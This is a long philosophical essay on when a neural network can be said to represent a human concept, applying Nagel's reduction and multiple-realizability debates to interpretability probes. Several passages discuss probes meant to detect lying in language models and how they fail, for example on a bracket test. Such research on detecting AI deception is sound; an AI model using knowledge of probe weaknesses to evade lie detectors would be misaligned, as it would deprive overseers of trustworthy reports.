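# What mapping must hold for a neural network to represent a human concept

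## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A network computes its output by arithmetic. Developers design the training process that sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, but they don't choose the numbers themselves. One way to study a trained network is to start from a human concept and look inside the network for something that corresponds to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach concept-based interpretability. Researchers who work this way say that a network "represents" truth, a user's gender, or an intention to deceive. Developers include such findings in their safety documents. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude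 Mythos Preview has a section on "internal representations mediating destructive actions".

The numbers inside a network are not labeled. Someone who says that some of them represent truth is proposing a mapping from the network's states, which can be written as lists of numbers, to a concept that people had long before networks existed. It takes work to tell good mappings of this kind from worthless ones.

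### A lie detector and the Moon landing

Language models can be instructed to play almost any role. In an experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to be a helpful assistant answered that the 1969 Moon landing was real. When instructed to be "a staunch conspiracy theorist", the same model answered that the government had obviously faked it. The researchers collected 8,916 answers of both kinds from three models and applied a range of probes from earlier work to them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, here truth or honesty, from the numbers inside the network.

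Suppose that a probe outputs "false" for the conspiracy theorist's answer, and that someone concludes that the model is lying. It is a natural thing to conclude. But it takes several steps to get there:

1. The probe's score for this answer falls on the side of the scale that its makers labelled "false".
2. That side of the scale stands for falsehood, and not for something that merely went along with falsehood in the training examples.
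3. What the network's state marks as false is the thing the sentence says, namely that the landing was a hoax.
4. The network believes that the landing was no hoax.
5. The network asserted the sentence, and was not just speaking a part.

Only the score is plain arithmetic. Everything after it lays a human concept over the numbers: falsehood, a particular proposition, belief, assertion.

Any of these steps can fail, and the step from the score to falsehood fails quite often. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test then presents the right answer in round brackets, against the instruction, and a wrong answer in square brackets, as instructed. They scored each probe on a scale where 1 means it separates true from false answers perfectly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks them exactly backwards. On Llama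 3.3 70B, a probe that follows a design by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave scored 0.91 on the role-play answers but 0.03 on the brackets, which means it rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful nearly every time. All but one of the earlier probes also fell below chance on this test. What they had learned in training had a lot to do with following instructions.

The step to belief raises a different problem because someone must first decide what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues take the model's beliefs to be what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, which they check by sampling five answers to each question. By that standard the conspiracy theorist's answer is a lie, even though it agrees with everything the persona believes. They justify this on practical grounds, since users get the same falsehood whatever produced it. *Audits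 Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. Nobody instructed the conspiracy theorist to deceive, so by this rule the same answer from the same network is not a lie.

### Layers, activation vectors and directions

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A layer is one stage of the computation: it takes in the lists that the stage below produced and computes new ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not start afresh but adds to what it received. Leaving out some technical detail, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe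 the step like this:

new list = old list + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token of the input. Each token has one at every layer, so anyone who wants to read a network's state has to choose a layer and a token. People often choose a layer near the middle and a token near the end of the sentence.

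A list of two numbers picks out a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand picks out a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, which researchers call activation space. A direction in that space is just another list of the same length, and one can measure how far an activation vector extends along it. Take a toy vector with three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiply the entries pairwise and add up the products:

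0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6

The simplest probe is such a weighted sum with a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the probe's makers have labelled everything above it "false", the probe classifies this vector as "false".

It helps to look at directions rather than single entries because a neuron (a single unit, which contributes one entry) often responds to several unrelated concepts, while a direction can draw on many entries at once. But some concepts may not have a direction of their own. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several counterexamples.

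Besides reading the numbers inside a network, researchers can intervene, which means changing some of those numbers in the middle of the computation and letting the remaining layers run on the changed values. Subtracting the direction from the toy vector gives (1.4, −1, −0.3), which lowers the weighted sum to 0.6 and flips the probe's output from "false" to "true". To find out whether the network's answer also changes, researchers have to run the rest of the network. The answer may not change if no later layer uses that direction.

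Researchers have a few standard ways to intervene on a network. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a well-known example in which researchers strengthened a component that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and the network fixated on the bridge. Ablation removes a component to test whether a behaviour depends on it. An interchange intervention, or patching, replaces part of the network's state on one input with the value it takes on another. Suppose a model is answering a question about Paris, and a researcher swaps in part of its state from a question about Rome. If the answer now fits Rome, that is evidence that this part carried the city's identity.

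### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. Sometimes a feature is something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes it is something in the world or in the input, such as a curve or a bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction that philosophers already use. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what the vehicle represents. If a vector represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the vector is the vehicle and the bridge is the content, so changing the vector's length does not change the bridge's.

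The distinction is useful because one can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. This is probably what happened in the bracket test. The probes had detected something in the network that was regular enough to support good scores on other data, but it was a mistake to label it "truth". One can also be fairly sure of the content without knowing the vehicle. For example, a model that translates well from French must in some way keep track of which language its input is in, even if one has no idea which numbers carry that information.

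Different fields use the word "represents" to mean different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings into three levels. At the loosest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter level requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could easily use. Researchers commonly test the format by checking whether a weighted sum can extract the information. The strictest level requires that the system actually use the information. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a network represents truth. Baker and colleagues don't say which level is correct, since each suits some kind of research. But the loosest level looks far too weak to support an accusation of lying, because a state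 that nothing in the network depends on cannot be part of why the network produced a given sentence.

### Representing something and believing it

Even when we have established that a network represents certain concepts, we still need to identify the whole proposition, the sort of thing that a full sentence expresses. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that we could not tell which from a list of active concepts.

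We also need to know what the system does with the proposition. A system may represent that an earthquake has struck a city because it takes this to be true, because it is trying to cause an earthquake, or because it is working out what would follow if there were one. Philosophers call believing and intending propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a proposition, and the same proposition can be believed or intended. Whether networks have such states is disputed. Chalmers suggests that the more modest words "model" and "goal" may serve many of the same purposes without requiring us to settle whether a machine has a mind.

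To play a conspiracy theorist well, a network plausibly has to represent the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax. It may also represent the claim that the landing was real. Finding either representation would not show which claim the network believes, just as a novelist's notes for a villain don't show her own opinions.

Lying is asserting something one does not believe, according to the usual philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues summarise. Deceiving is causing someone to hold a false belief on purpose, which can be done without a false sentence, as when a footballer feints. Jokes, fiction, role-play and honest mistakes all produce false sentences without lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only acquire a reflex that links the question to the words, and that it is not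 lying in either case. They tested four kinds of lie detector and concluded that none can support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Three criteria, and an older question

Interpretability researchers use three main criteria to judge whether a mapping from internal states to a concept is good. Linear decodability holds if a probe that uses only a weighted sum of activations can predict the concept on new inputs. Causal abstraction holds if interventions on the network have the same effects, under the mapping, as the corresponding interventions on a simple causal model stated in terms of the concept. Intervention consistency holds if changing the state mapped to the concept changes the network's behaviour in the way expected from the concept's role.

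All three depend on access to the network's insides, but philosophers have long had reason to doubt that access alone would solve the problem. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an investigator who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and wants to work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers observes that interpreting an AI system is much the same task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what neuroscientists would still have to do if they could record and alter every detail of a working brain, and cite many writers who thought that a good explanation of thought would still be far off. People who study artificial networks are more or less in this position already. They can read and overwrite any number they like, within the limits of their computing budget, but they lack a principled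 way to say which numbers go with which concept. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they write that labelling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice.

Philosophers of science ask a more general version of this question, which is when a term from one theory may be linked to states that another theory describes. Physicists, for example, link the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules. A statement that makes such a link is called a bridge law. The statement "This direction in this layer is the network's belief that the sentence is false" has the same form, because it links a psychological term, "belief", to a mathematical object, a direction.

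## What Nagel's account of reduction asks of a bridge law

People knew how to use the word "temperature" long before they knew what a gas consists of. Anyone who can read a mercury thermometer knows what it means for milk to be at 10 °C. If they later read in a physics book that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules (their average energy of motion), they may wonder what they had been talking about before, since it can hardly have been molecules if they had never heard of any. The philosopher Ernest Nagel discusses this puzzle in *The Structure of Science* (1961) before giving the best-known account of reduction.

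For Nagel, to reduce a theory is to explain it by another theory, usually one devised for a different subject. Some reductions are easy to follow because both theories use the same terms. Galileo's laws of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, for example, both use distance, time and speed. The reduction of the theory of heat to mechanics is harder to follow because the term "temperature" is not among the basic terms of mechanics. Apart from trivial exceptions, a valid argument can't have a conclusion containing a term that its premises lack, so mechanics alone cannot yield a law about temperature.

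Nagel therefore sets two conditions. Connectability requires bridge laws, which are assumptions that relate whatever the missing term stands for to something the reducing theory already describes. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from premises that include the bridge laws.

### Deriving a gas law from mechanics

Nagel's example is the Boyle-Charles law, under which the pressure of a fixed amount of gas times its volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* gives a fuller derivation than Nagel does.

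Picture a box of volume V that contains N molecules, each of mass m. The molecules are tiny compared with the distances between them, and they bounce off the walls without losing energy. Each bounce pushes on the wall. A molecule that flies at the wall twice as fast pushes twice as hard and also comes back twice as often, so its contribution grows with the square of its speed in that direction. Mechanics gives the pressure p as

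p = (Nm/V) × mean of vₓ²

where vₓ is a molecule's velocity towards or away from the wall. The molecules have no preferred direction, so the mean of vₓ² is one third of the mean of v², the square of the full speed. A molecule's kinetic energy is ½mv². If E is the mean kinetic energy per molecule, it follows that

pV = (2/3)NE

Everything in this equation belongs to mechanics. The gas law is pV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that converts degrees into units of energy. To get from one equation to the other, we need a bridge law:

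E = (3/2)kT

Substituting (3/2)kT for the mean kinetic energy gives pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT, which is the gas law. If someone heats a sealed box of gas from 300 to 600 kelvin, the mean kinetic energy doubles by the bridge law, and the pressure doubles by mechanics.

Nagel more or less grants that the bridge law looks chosen to make the algebra work, since in his account comparing the two equations suggests the link. But there is also a separate reason to believe the law. Tešić describes two gases separated by a frictionless piston. The piston settles where the pressures are equal, but it keeps jiggling because the molecules hit it at irregular moments. The jiggling transfers energy from the side with more energetic molecules to the other side until the mean kinetic energies match. Two gases left in contact long enough also reach the same temperature. So equal temperature goes with equal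 mean kinetic energy, and this much doesn't depend on the gas law.

### Why the link is not enough

Suppose physicists had the bridge law but not the derivation. They might have found by measurement that E and (3/2)kT are always equal, without knowing how moving molecules produce pressure. They could then translate every statement about temperature into one about energy, and back. But they could not explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire, because restating the can's temperature as energy does not explain why its pressure rises.

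They would also have a harder time noticing a bad link. Suppose someone had linked temperature to the molecules' typical speed instead of their energy, making the two proportional. For any one gas, this link would rank all samples correctly, since a hotter sample always has faster molecules. But energy grows with the square of speed, so mechanics combined with this link would imply that doubling the temperature of a sealed box of gas quadruples the pressure, when the pressure only doubles. The link would also fail if someone changed the gas, because at the same temperature helium atoms move about three times as fast as the heavier argon atoms.

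This matters for probes because researchers often grade them by ranking, as von Klinski and colleagues did with lie detectors. The speed link would get a perfect score if it were graded this way on helium samples alone.

Nagel has another reason for keeping derivability as a separate condition. If the bridge law is a biconditional ("A if and only if B"), one can replace A with B in any law about A and add the result to the reducing theory as a new assumption. The old law then follows, but only because its translated version was assumed. In the gas example, this would amount to assuming pV = (2/3)NE instead of deriving it from collisions. Nagel remarks that such an addition may add almost nothing to the theory's explanatory power.

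For this reason he adds conditions beyond the logical ones. The assumptions of the reducing theory need support from evidence, and the reduction should lead to new laws or improve old ones. If the molecular theory of gases yielded only the Boyle-Charles law, it would be "dead wood", because the only evidence for the bridge law would be the law it was introduced to derive. But by allowing for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, physicists also derived van der Waals' law from the theory, which fits real gases better. They also calculated the number of molecules in a litre of gas from experiments on heat, on the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and on crystals, and the answers agreed.

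### What kind of statement a bridge law is

Nagel lists three things a bridge law might be. It might follow from the meanings of the words, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. It might be a convention that someone decides on. Or it might be a factual hypothesis, which could turn out false.

Nagel rejects the first option for temperature because nobody can discover that hot gases have energetic molecules by reflecting on the word "hot". Redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy doesn't help either, because the old gas law was about temperature in the old sense, and one would still have to show that the two senses are connected.

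Nagel thinks that whether a bridge law is a convention or a factual claim depends on how scientists set up the theory. If they can calculate the energy of a gas's molecules only from its temperature, they can't test the bridge law, and it serves as a rule for applying the theory. If they can also calculate this energy from other measurements, such as the gas's viscosity, they can check whether it is proportional to temperature, and the same sentence becomes a hypothesis.

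I think of the label on a probe as changing its status in much the same way.

When researchers train a probe on sentences they have marked true or false, they choose which side of its scale stands for "false". At that point the label is close to a convention. It becomes a hypothesis once they can find out in some other way what the network treats as false, for instance by checking which answers it uses in later reasoning.

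Other philosophers think a bridge law should state an identity, such as that light waves are electromagnetic waves, and not just a true factual link. Tešić traces this argument to Lawrence Sklar. Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, offers a test for telling identities from causal connections. It makes sense to ask how one thing causes another, but if the two are identical, there is no causal link to explain. In the version of Nagel's account that Tešić discusses, by contrast, a reliable correlation is enough for a reduction, though not enough to establish that the two things are identical.

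The difference matters a lot for an accusation of lying. If a direction in activation space merely correlates with a belief, the belief might have its effects through a different part of the network, and removing the direction might change nothing.

Philosophers also disagree about the logical form of bridge laws. They are usually presented as biconditionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Reduction*. Nagel allowed one-way links of the form "if B, then A", but warned that they do not in general guarantee the derivation. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, replies to critics of reduction that a one-way link often suffices, and that refuting one proposed link leaves open whether another would work. He also points out that requiring only that a link permit the derivation excludes very little. The statement "if the reducing theory is true,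 then so is the reduced theory" would meet that requirement, but nobody would have a reason to accept it without a more modest link to support it.

The conclusions we can draw from a probe depend on whether the bridge law holds in one direction or both. The statement "if the score is above 1, the network represents the sentence as false" lets us infer from a high score that the network represents the sentence as false. It lets us infer nothing from a low score, because the network might also represent falsehood in some other way. To conclude from a low score that a model isn't lying, we also need the converse, that if the network represents the sentence as false, the score is above 1. Jerry Fodor's objection to reduction, that many different physical states can realize one psychological state, mainly threatens this converse.

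### Correcting the old theory, or replacing it

Nagel's two formal conditions, which require only derivation with the help of bridge laws, are too weak on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two fair objections to them: every theory would reduce to itself, because it follows from itself, and to any inconsistent theory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Nagel's further conditions deal with both objections reasonably well. Deriving a theory from itself brings no new laws or evidence, and evidence could not support a self-contradictory theory.

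Another formal worry, harder to dismiss, is that the derivation in the gas example also runs backwards, as Kuipers notes. If one starts with pV = NkT and replaces kT by (2/3)E, one gets pV = (2/3)NE, so the mechanical result seems to reduce to the theory of heat. Kuipers proposes a weaker bridge law, on which two gases are in thermal equilibrium exactly when their molecules have the same mean kinetic energy. If measured pressure is also identified with the force of the molecules on the walls, one can derive the gas law from mechanics but not the mechanical hypothesis from the gas law. Kuipers concludes that the usual bridge law, though true, already contains part of what the two theories were supposed to contribute.

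Another objection is that the old theory is often false if the new one is true. According to Kepler's laws, the planets move in ellipses. According to Newton's theory, the planets also pull on each other, so their orbits can't be exact ellipses. Needham credits the physicist Pierre Duhem with seeing this long before Nagel wrote. A true theory does not logically imply a false one, so strict derivability fails even in this famous scientific success.

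Kenneth Schaffner's answer, from 1967, was to derive a corrected version of the old theory. Tešić describes a later form of Schaffner's model, which has three steps. Scientists first add assumptions about the particular case to the reducing theory and derive a special version of it. They then use bridge laws to translate this version into the old theory's terms. Finally, they show that the result is strongly analogous to the old theory, meaning it shares the old theory's essential terms and fits the observations at least as well. To keep reductions from being trivial, the model also requires that the added assumptions not imply the old theory by themselves and not be foreign to the concepts of the reducing theory. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend this approach and argue that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection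 or are open philosophical questions rather than refutations.

Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle, known as New Wave reductionists, made central the question of how much correction of the old theory is too much. In their model, scientists use the reducing theory to build an image of the old theory, usually with some limiting assumptions, and then compare the image with the original. If the match is close, the reduction is "smooth" and the things the old theory described survive under a new description. If the match is poor, the reduction is "bumpy" and the new theory replaces the old one. For example, chemists explained burning by oxygen and stopped believing in phlogiston.

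On this account, bridge laws come last, if at all, because the resemblance between the theories is what justifies linking their terms. Ronald Endicott objected that the model describes either replacement, which is not reduction, or smooth reduction, in which case it restates Nagel's model. The objection seems right as a point about originality. Still, the range from smooth to bumpy helps in thinking about networks, because a mapping to a human concept can be partly right. For example, a state that researchers have labelled "true" might turn out to track what well-informed writers would assert, which would agree with the truth on most questions but differ from it wherever those writers are mistaken. Whether to call that a corrected notion of truth or a replacement for it depends on how many of the concept's uses survive.

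### Three questions to put to a mapping

A claim that a network represents a concept has the parts that Nagel's account needs: a vocabulary that people already use, a lower-level description in numbers, and a proposed link between them. This is true even though a probe is not a theory and Nagel was not writing about neural networks. The link is a mathematical function rather than a sentence, but that matters little, since *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) uses "bridge maps" with precise mathematical definitions. Nagel's conditions suggest three questions to ask about any such mapping.

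**Does it connect the concept to states of the network?** Every probe comes with a label, but a complete answer also has to specify the layer, the token, the direction, the threshold and the range of inputs for which the link is supposed to hold. The gas example shows why the range matters. The molecules of a gas always have a mean kinetic energy, but Needham points out that a gas has a temperature only when it is in equilibrium, so the bridge law must be restricted to equilibrium. Physicists can describe equilibrium in molecular terms, as a particular distribution of energies, but the formula for this distribution contains the temperature. Needham concludes that defining temperature this way would be circular.

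The claim that a direction represents falsehood "whenever the model is assessing a factual statement" may be circular in a similar way, because assessing is itself a psychological concept. Unless researchers can say which inputs or internal states count as assessing, they have explained one human concept using another that they haven't connected to the network.

**Do the generalizations involving the concept follow?** People use concepts in relation to one another. For example, a sentence and its negation can't both be false, and if a network represents a user as a woman, one expects it to choose feminine adjectives when it addresses her in French. If a probe gives high scores to sentences that the network supposedly represents as false, then the network's computation, together with this link, should explain why a sentence with a high score has a negation with a low one. Checking a thousand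 pairs would be valuable because it would establish the pattern, but it wouldn't explain it, just as stating pV = (2/3)NE doesn't explain the equation without a derivation from molecular collisions.

We can't expect strict logical proofs here, because the generalizations people make about beliefs and intentions have exceptions and the network's arithmetic is too long to follow by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint that Nagel's model is too narrow for fields such as biology and neuroscience, which have no fully developed theories to derive. Williams and colleagues hold that the ultimate goal of mechanistic interpretability is to explain how parts work together to produce a behaviour. They distinguish these mechanistic explanations from explanations that appeal to laws.

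But one can relax the demand for deduction and still require an explanation. *Nagel on reduction* argues for admitting a broader class of inferences that allow for approximation. In *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, Weiskopf keeps two requirements from Nagel's model when he turns to the mind and the brain. The mapping should preserve the kinds of thing that psychology describes, and it should preserve most of psychology's power to explain. He treats both as matters of degree, so a mapping for "false" that accounts for negation but not for the network's later output would be a partial success.

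A bridge law must be a law rather than an accidental regularity, so it has to hold in unobserved and counterfactual cases. As *A Modest Proposal* notes, philosophers commonly distinguish the two by saying that only laws support claims about what would have happened. Every coin in a drawer may happen to be Danish, but this gives no reason to think that a British coin would have been Danish if someone had put it there. The link between temperature and energy is useful because physicists can apply it to gases they have not yet heated.

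For a network, the unobserved cases include new topics, new languages and new instructions. The probe that did well on role-play failed on such a case when it ranked almost every bracket answer backwards. Its label had described a regularity in one collection of examples, much as the speed link describes helium. The counterfactual cases concern what the network would have done if its state had been different. Interpretability researchers are better placed to test these than physicists are, because they can intervene on any activation vector, while physicists cannot reset the velocity of each molecule in a box.

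The second of these questions presupposes that someone has written down the generalizations to test. Nagel asks that, before any reduction, the laws on both sides be stated explicitly, in terms with fixed rules of use. He admits that working scientists rarely meet this standard in full. They came close with "temperature", but researchers have not yet agreed whether a model that plays a conspiracy theorist is telling a "lie", so two groups could examine the same direction in the same network and reasonably disagree about whether the right generalizations follow.

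## Multiple realizability: one concept, many internal states

A two-way bridge law requires the same lower-level state to be present wherever the concept applies. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mental states very probably don't meet this requirement. He was attacking the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) quotes his main point, that anyone who identifies pain with a physical-chemical state has to find one that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. There is probably no such state, because an octopus's brain is so unlike a human's.

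The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* states the argument with two premises. The first, the thesis of multiple realizability, is that distinct physical kinds can realize each mental kind. The second is that a mental kind with distinct physical realizers isn't identical to any one of them. Putnam needed only one multiply realizable mental kind, because the theory he attacked covered every mental kind and a single counterexample would have refuted it.

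### Gresham's law

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics, psychology and the other sciences outside basic physics. His example is Gresham's law. As Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, states it, if two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic value, people hoard the more valuable kind until it drops out of circulation. Fodor's case against reducing this law to physics goes roughly like this:

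1. To reduce the law, physicists would need a bridge law that links monetary exchanges to a physical kind.
2. A kind is a category that figures in the laws of some science. Plenty of things have been within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about them as such.
3. People make monetary exchanges with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Under a physical description, these events have nothing interesting in common.
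4. The only physical description that fits all monetary exchanges and nothing else is therefore a disjunction, a long list of different descriptions joined by "or".
5. This disjunction is not a physical kind, because no law of physics mentions it.
6. Laws connect kinds with kinds, so a statement that links monetary exchanges to the disjunction may be true, but it isn't a law.

Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the universe is over and then lists every monetary exchange that took place. The list would be accurate, but a bridge law also has to cover the exchanges that people could have made and didn't.

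Fodor argues that even if each item on the list obeys physical laws, joining those laws with "or" need not give another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But it would be odd to call it a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

Fodor accepts that every exchange of money is a physical event and that physics could in principle explain its outcome, but he rejects the demand that each economic kind match a physical one. He thinks the real point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms behind such events. On his account, Gresham's law can have exceptions, though the laws of physics have none, because some physical realizations of its "if" part may not lead to any realization of its "then" part. He expected psychology to be in the same position as economics, and thought computers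 would make reduction harder still, since a machine might share a person's psychology without having neurons.

### Jade and pain

Jaegwon Kim agrees with Fodor that pain has very different realizers, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If millions of green jade samples all turned out to be jadeite, they would give us no good reason to expect nephrite to be green.

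Philosophers say "jade" is not projectible because observations of some instances don't support conclusions about the rest. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this with a medical case. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the results would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though nobody in the study had lupus.

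This trouble comes from disjunctions whose members are too dissimilar. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can still learn about the non-African ones by studying the African ones, because emeralds resemble one another in the ways that matter.

Kim then presents Fodor with a dilemma. As a matter of natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states that realize pain. If the disjunction of these states is too mixed to figure in laws, it is hard to see how pain could figure in them. If pain can figure in laws, the disjunction should be able to as well, and Fodor loses his objection to the bridge law. Kim prefers the first option, on which pain is not a scientific kind. For example, sharp pains at random intervals may make humans anxious because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with different wiring.

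Kim does not conclude that psychology is bogus. He proposes local reductions, which use bridge laws restricted to one type of structure:

If a system has structure T, then it is in pain if and only if it is in physical state P.

Humans would have one such law, reptiles another and Martians a third. The structure could be as narrow as a single individual at a particular time, though Kim thinks members of a species are similar enough to make studying the whole species worthwhile.

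A local bridge law still runs in both directions, and concluding from a low probe score that a model is not lying requires a two-way law. A researcher could hardly establish such a law for all possible networks, but might establish one for a single network and a specified range of inputs. That result would not support conclusions about any other network.

### What the replies save

According to Block, Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 by distinguishing closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. Pain is open because creatures made of silicon could have it, even if none exist. Block thinks the distinction helps Kim, which seems right, since a category with no fixed membership looks even harder to project than one with two members.

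Fodor's other response was to insist that the higher-level regularities plainly exist, whatever realizes them. Loewer quotes him admitting that he doesn't know why there is anything except physics. Loewer separates two readings of Fodor's view. On the first, the laws of economics are facts over and above physics. On the second, physics fixes all the regularities there are, and economists describe some of them in their own vocabulary. Loewer argues that Fodor is committed to the first reading and that it is very implausible. The second is enough for interpretability, because we can say that a network represents truth without supposing that anything except arithmetic determines its activations.

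Block suggests that such different mechanisms behave alike because only some structures can do what a thinker does, and natural selection, learning and deliberate design push systems towards those structures. Teacups can talk in Disney films, for example, but real teacups don't have the structure for it. The realizers of a mental state therefore probably have more in common than things picked at random.

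Block therefore distinguishes two sorts of property. Some come from what selection or design favours, within the limits that nature imposes. For example, when an animal has learned to respond to one stimulus, its tendency to respond to others falls off along a curve that is similar for pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. Other properties are accidents of how a particular system is built. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for hand and cheek happen to be adjacent. We can expect the curve in other evolved creatures, but have little reason to expect a Martian to have the link between hand and cheek.

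For Block, a category's projectibility comes in degrees and depends on what one wants to project. Training plausibly shapes networks in some of the ways that selection shapes animals. If good prediction depends on tracking which city a text is about, we can expect most capable language models to track it, but we can't expect them to do so in the same layer or to share an oddity such as a "Paris" direction that also responds to fashion.

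Other philosophers side more with Kim. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, notes that jadeite and nephrite share many properties, but for different reasons. She argues that if mental states are defined by their function and have many realizers, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be separate sciences. Findings about how belief works in people would then only suggest hypotheses about belief in language models.

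Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, questions whether the variety of realizers matters so much for explanation. Putnam had argued that a square peg's size and shape explain why it won't go through a round hole, and that a description of its molecules doesn't. Sober replies that a description can explain more than we need and still be an explanation. Different brands of cigarette might contain different carcinogens, but a chemist who identifies the carcinogen in one brand has helped to explain why its smokers get cancer.

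If an engineer traces one model's false answer to a particular state in a particular layer, her explanation holds even if every other model produces such answers differently. But she can't assume that a monitor built on that state will work on other models.

### How common is it?

These arguments assume that multiple realization happens, but some philosophers doubt that it happens much. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that Putnam's followers had compared psychological states with brain states defined in unrealistically fine detail. Neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by what the areas do, and by that standard humans and other animals may share many brain states despite their physical differences. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, argue that natural cases are relatively uncommon and that the evidence for them is much weaker than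 philosophers have assumed. They think a special science such as psychology is justified by finding causes that make a difference to what happens, whether or not its kinds have many realizers.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think that artificial networks challenge these doubts. Someone who says a human and a cat have the same brain area can point to anatomy as well as function, but counting part of a language model as that area would mean ignoring anatomy altogether. "Brain area" would then mean "whatever performs this function", which is the kind of abstract state that Putnam and Fodor had in mind. McGrath and Russin call deep networks the most plausible alternate realizations so far of human abilities such as recognising speech and processing language, but they add that nobody has conclusively shown this for a particular model and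 ability.

McGrath and Russin also argue that even if the mind could run on different hardware, it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore the hardware. Both sides had assumed that it does. Many of Fodor's allies concluded from multiple realizability that psychologists can ignore the hardware, while Bechtel and Mundale argued that the mind must not be multiply realized because neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal. McGrath and Russin use chess as a counterexample. People can play it with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn is not a matter of physical make-up. Still, someone trying to work out the rules by watching would do well to notice that all the pieces in the front row look alike, even though someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the shape of the pieces.

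Interpretability researchers are mostly in the position of the person who doesn't know the rules of chess. They can learn about a concept from one network without assuming that every network handles it the same way. McGrath and Russin also think the findings may lead researchers to revise the concept, since psychologists have rarely defined their terms as exactly as chess players have defined "pawn".

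### Four kinds of variation in networks

When someone says that a concept has different realizers in neural networks, they may have any of four situations in mind.

The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses activation vectors with 768 entries, and the medium version uses 1,024, so a direction in one cannot be a direction in the other. This difference may be superficial, just as two maps of a city can show the same layout at different scales. To find out whether the models differ more deeply, researchers have to look for a transformation that converts one model's vectors into the other's.

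**Different training seeds.** A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds can end up with different weights and activations. Some of these differences are trivial. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A sceptic about multiple realization could fairly say that this is one mechanism with its parts in a different order. Seeds would produce multiple realization in an interesting sense only if the two networks solved the task by different methods.

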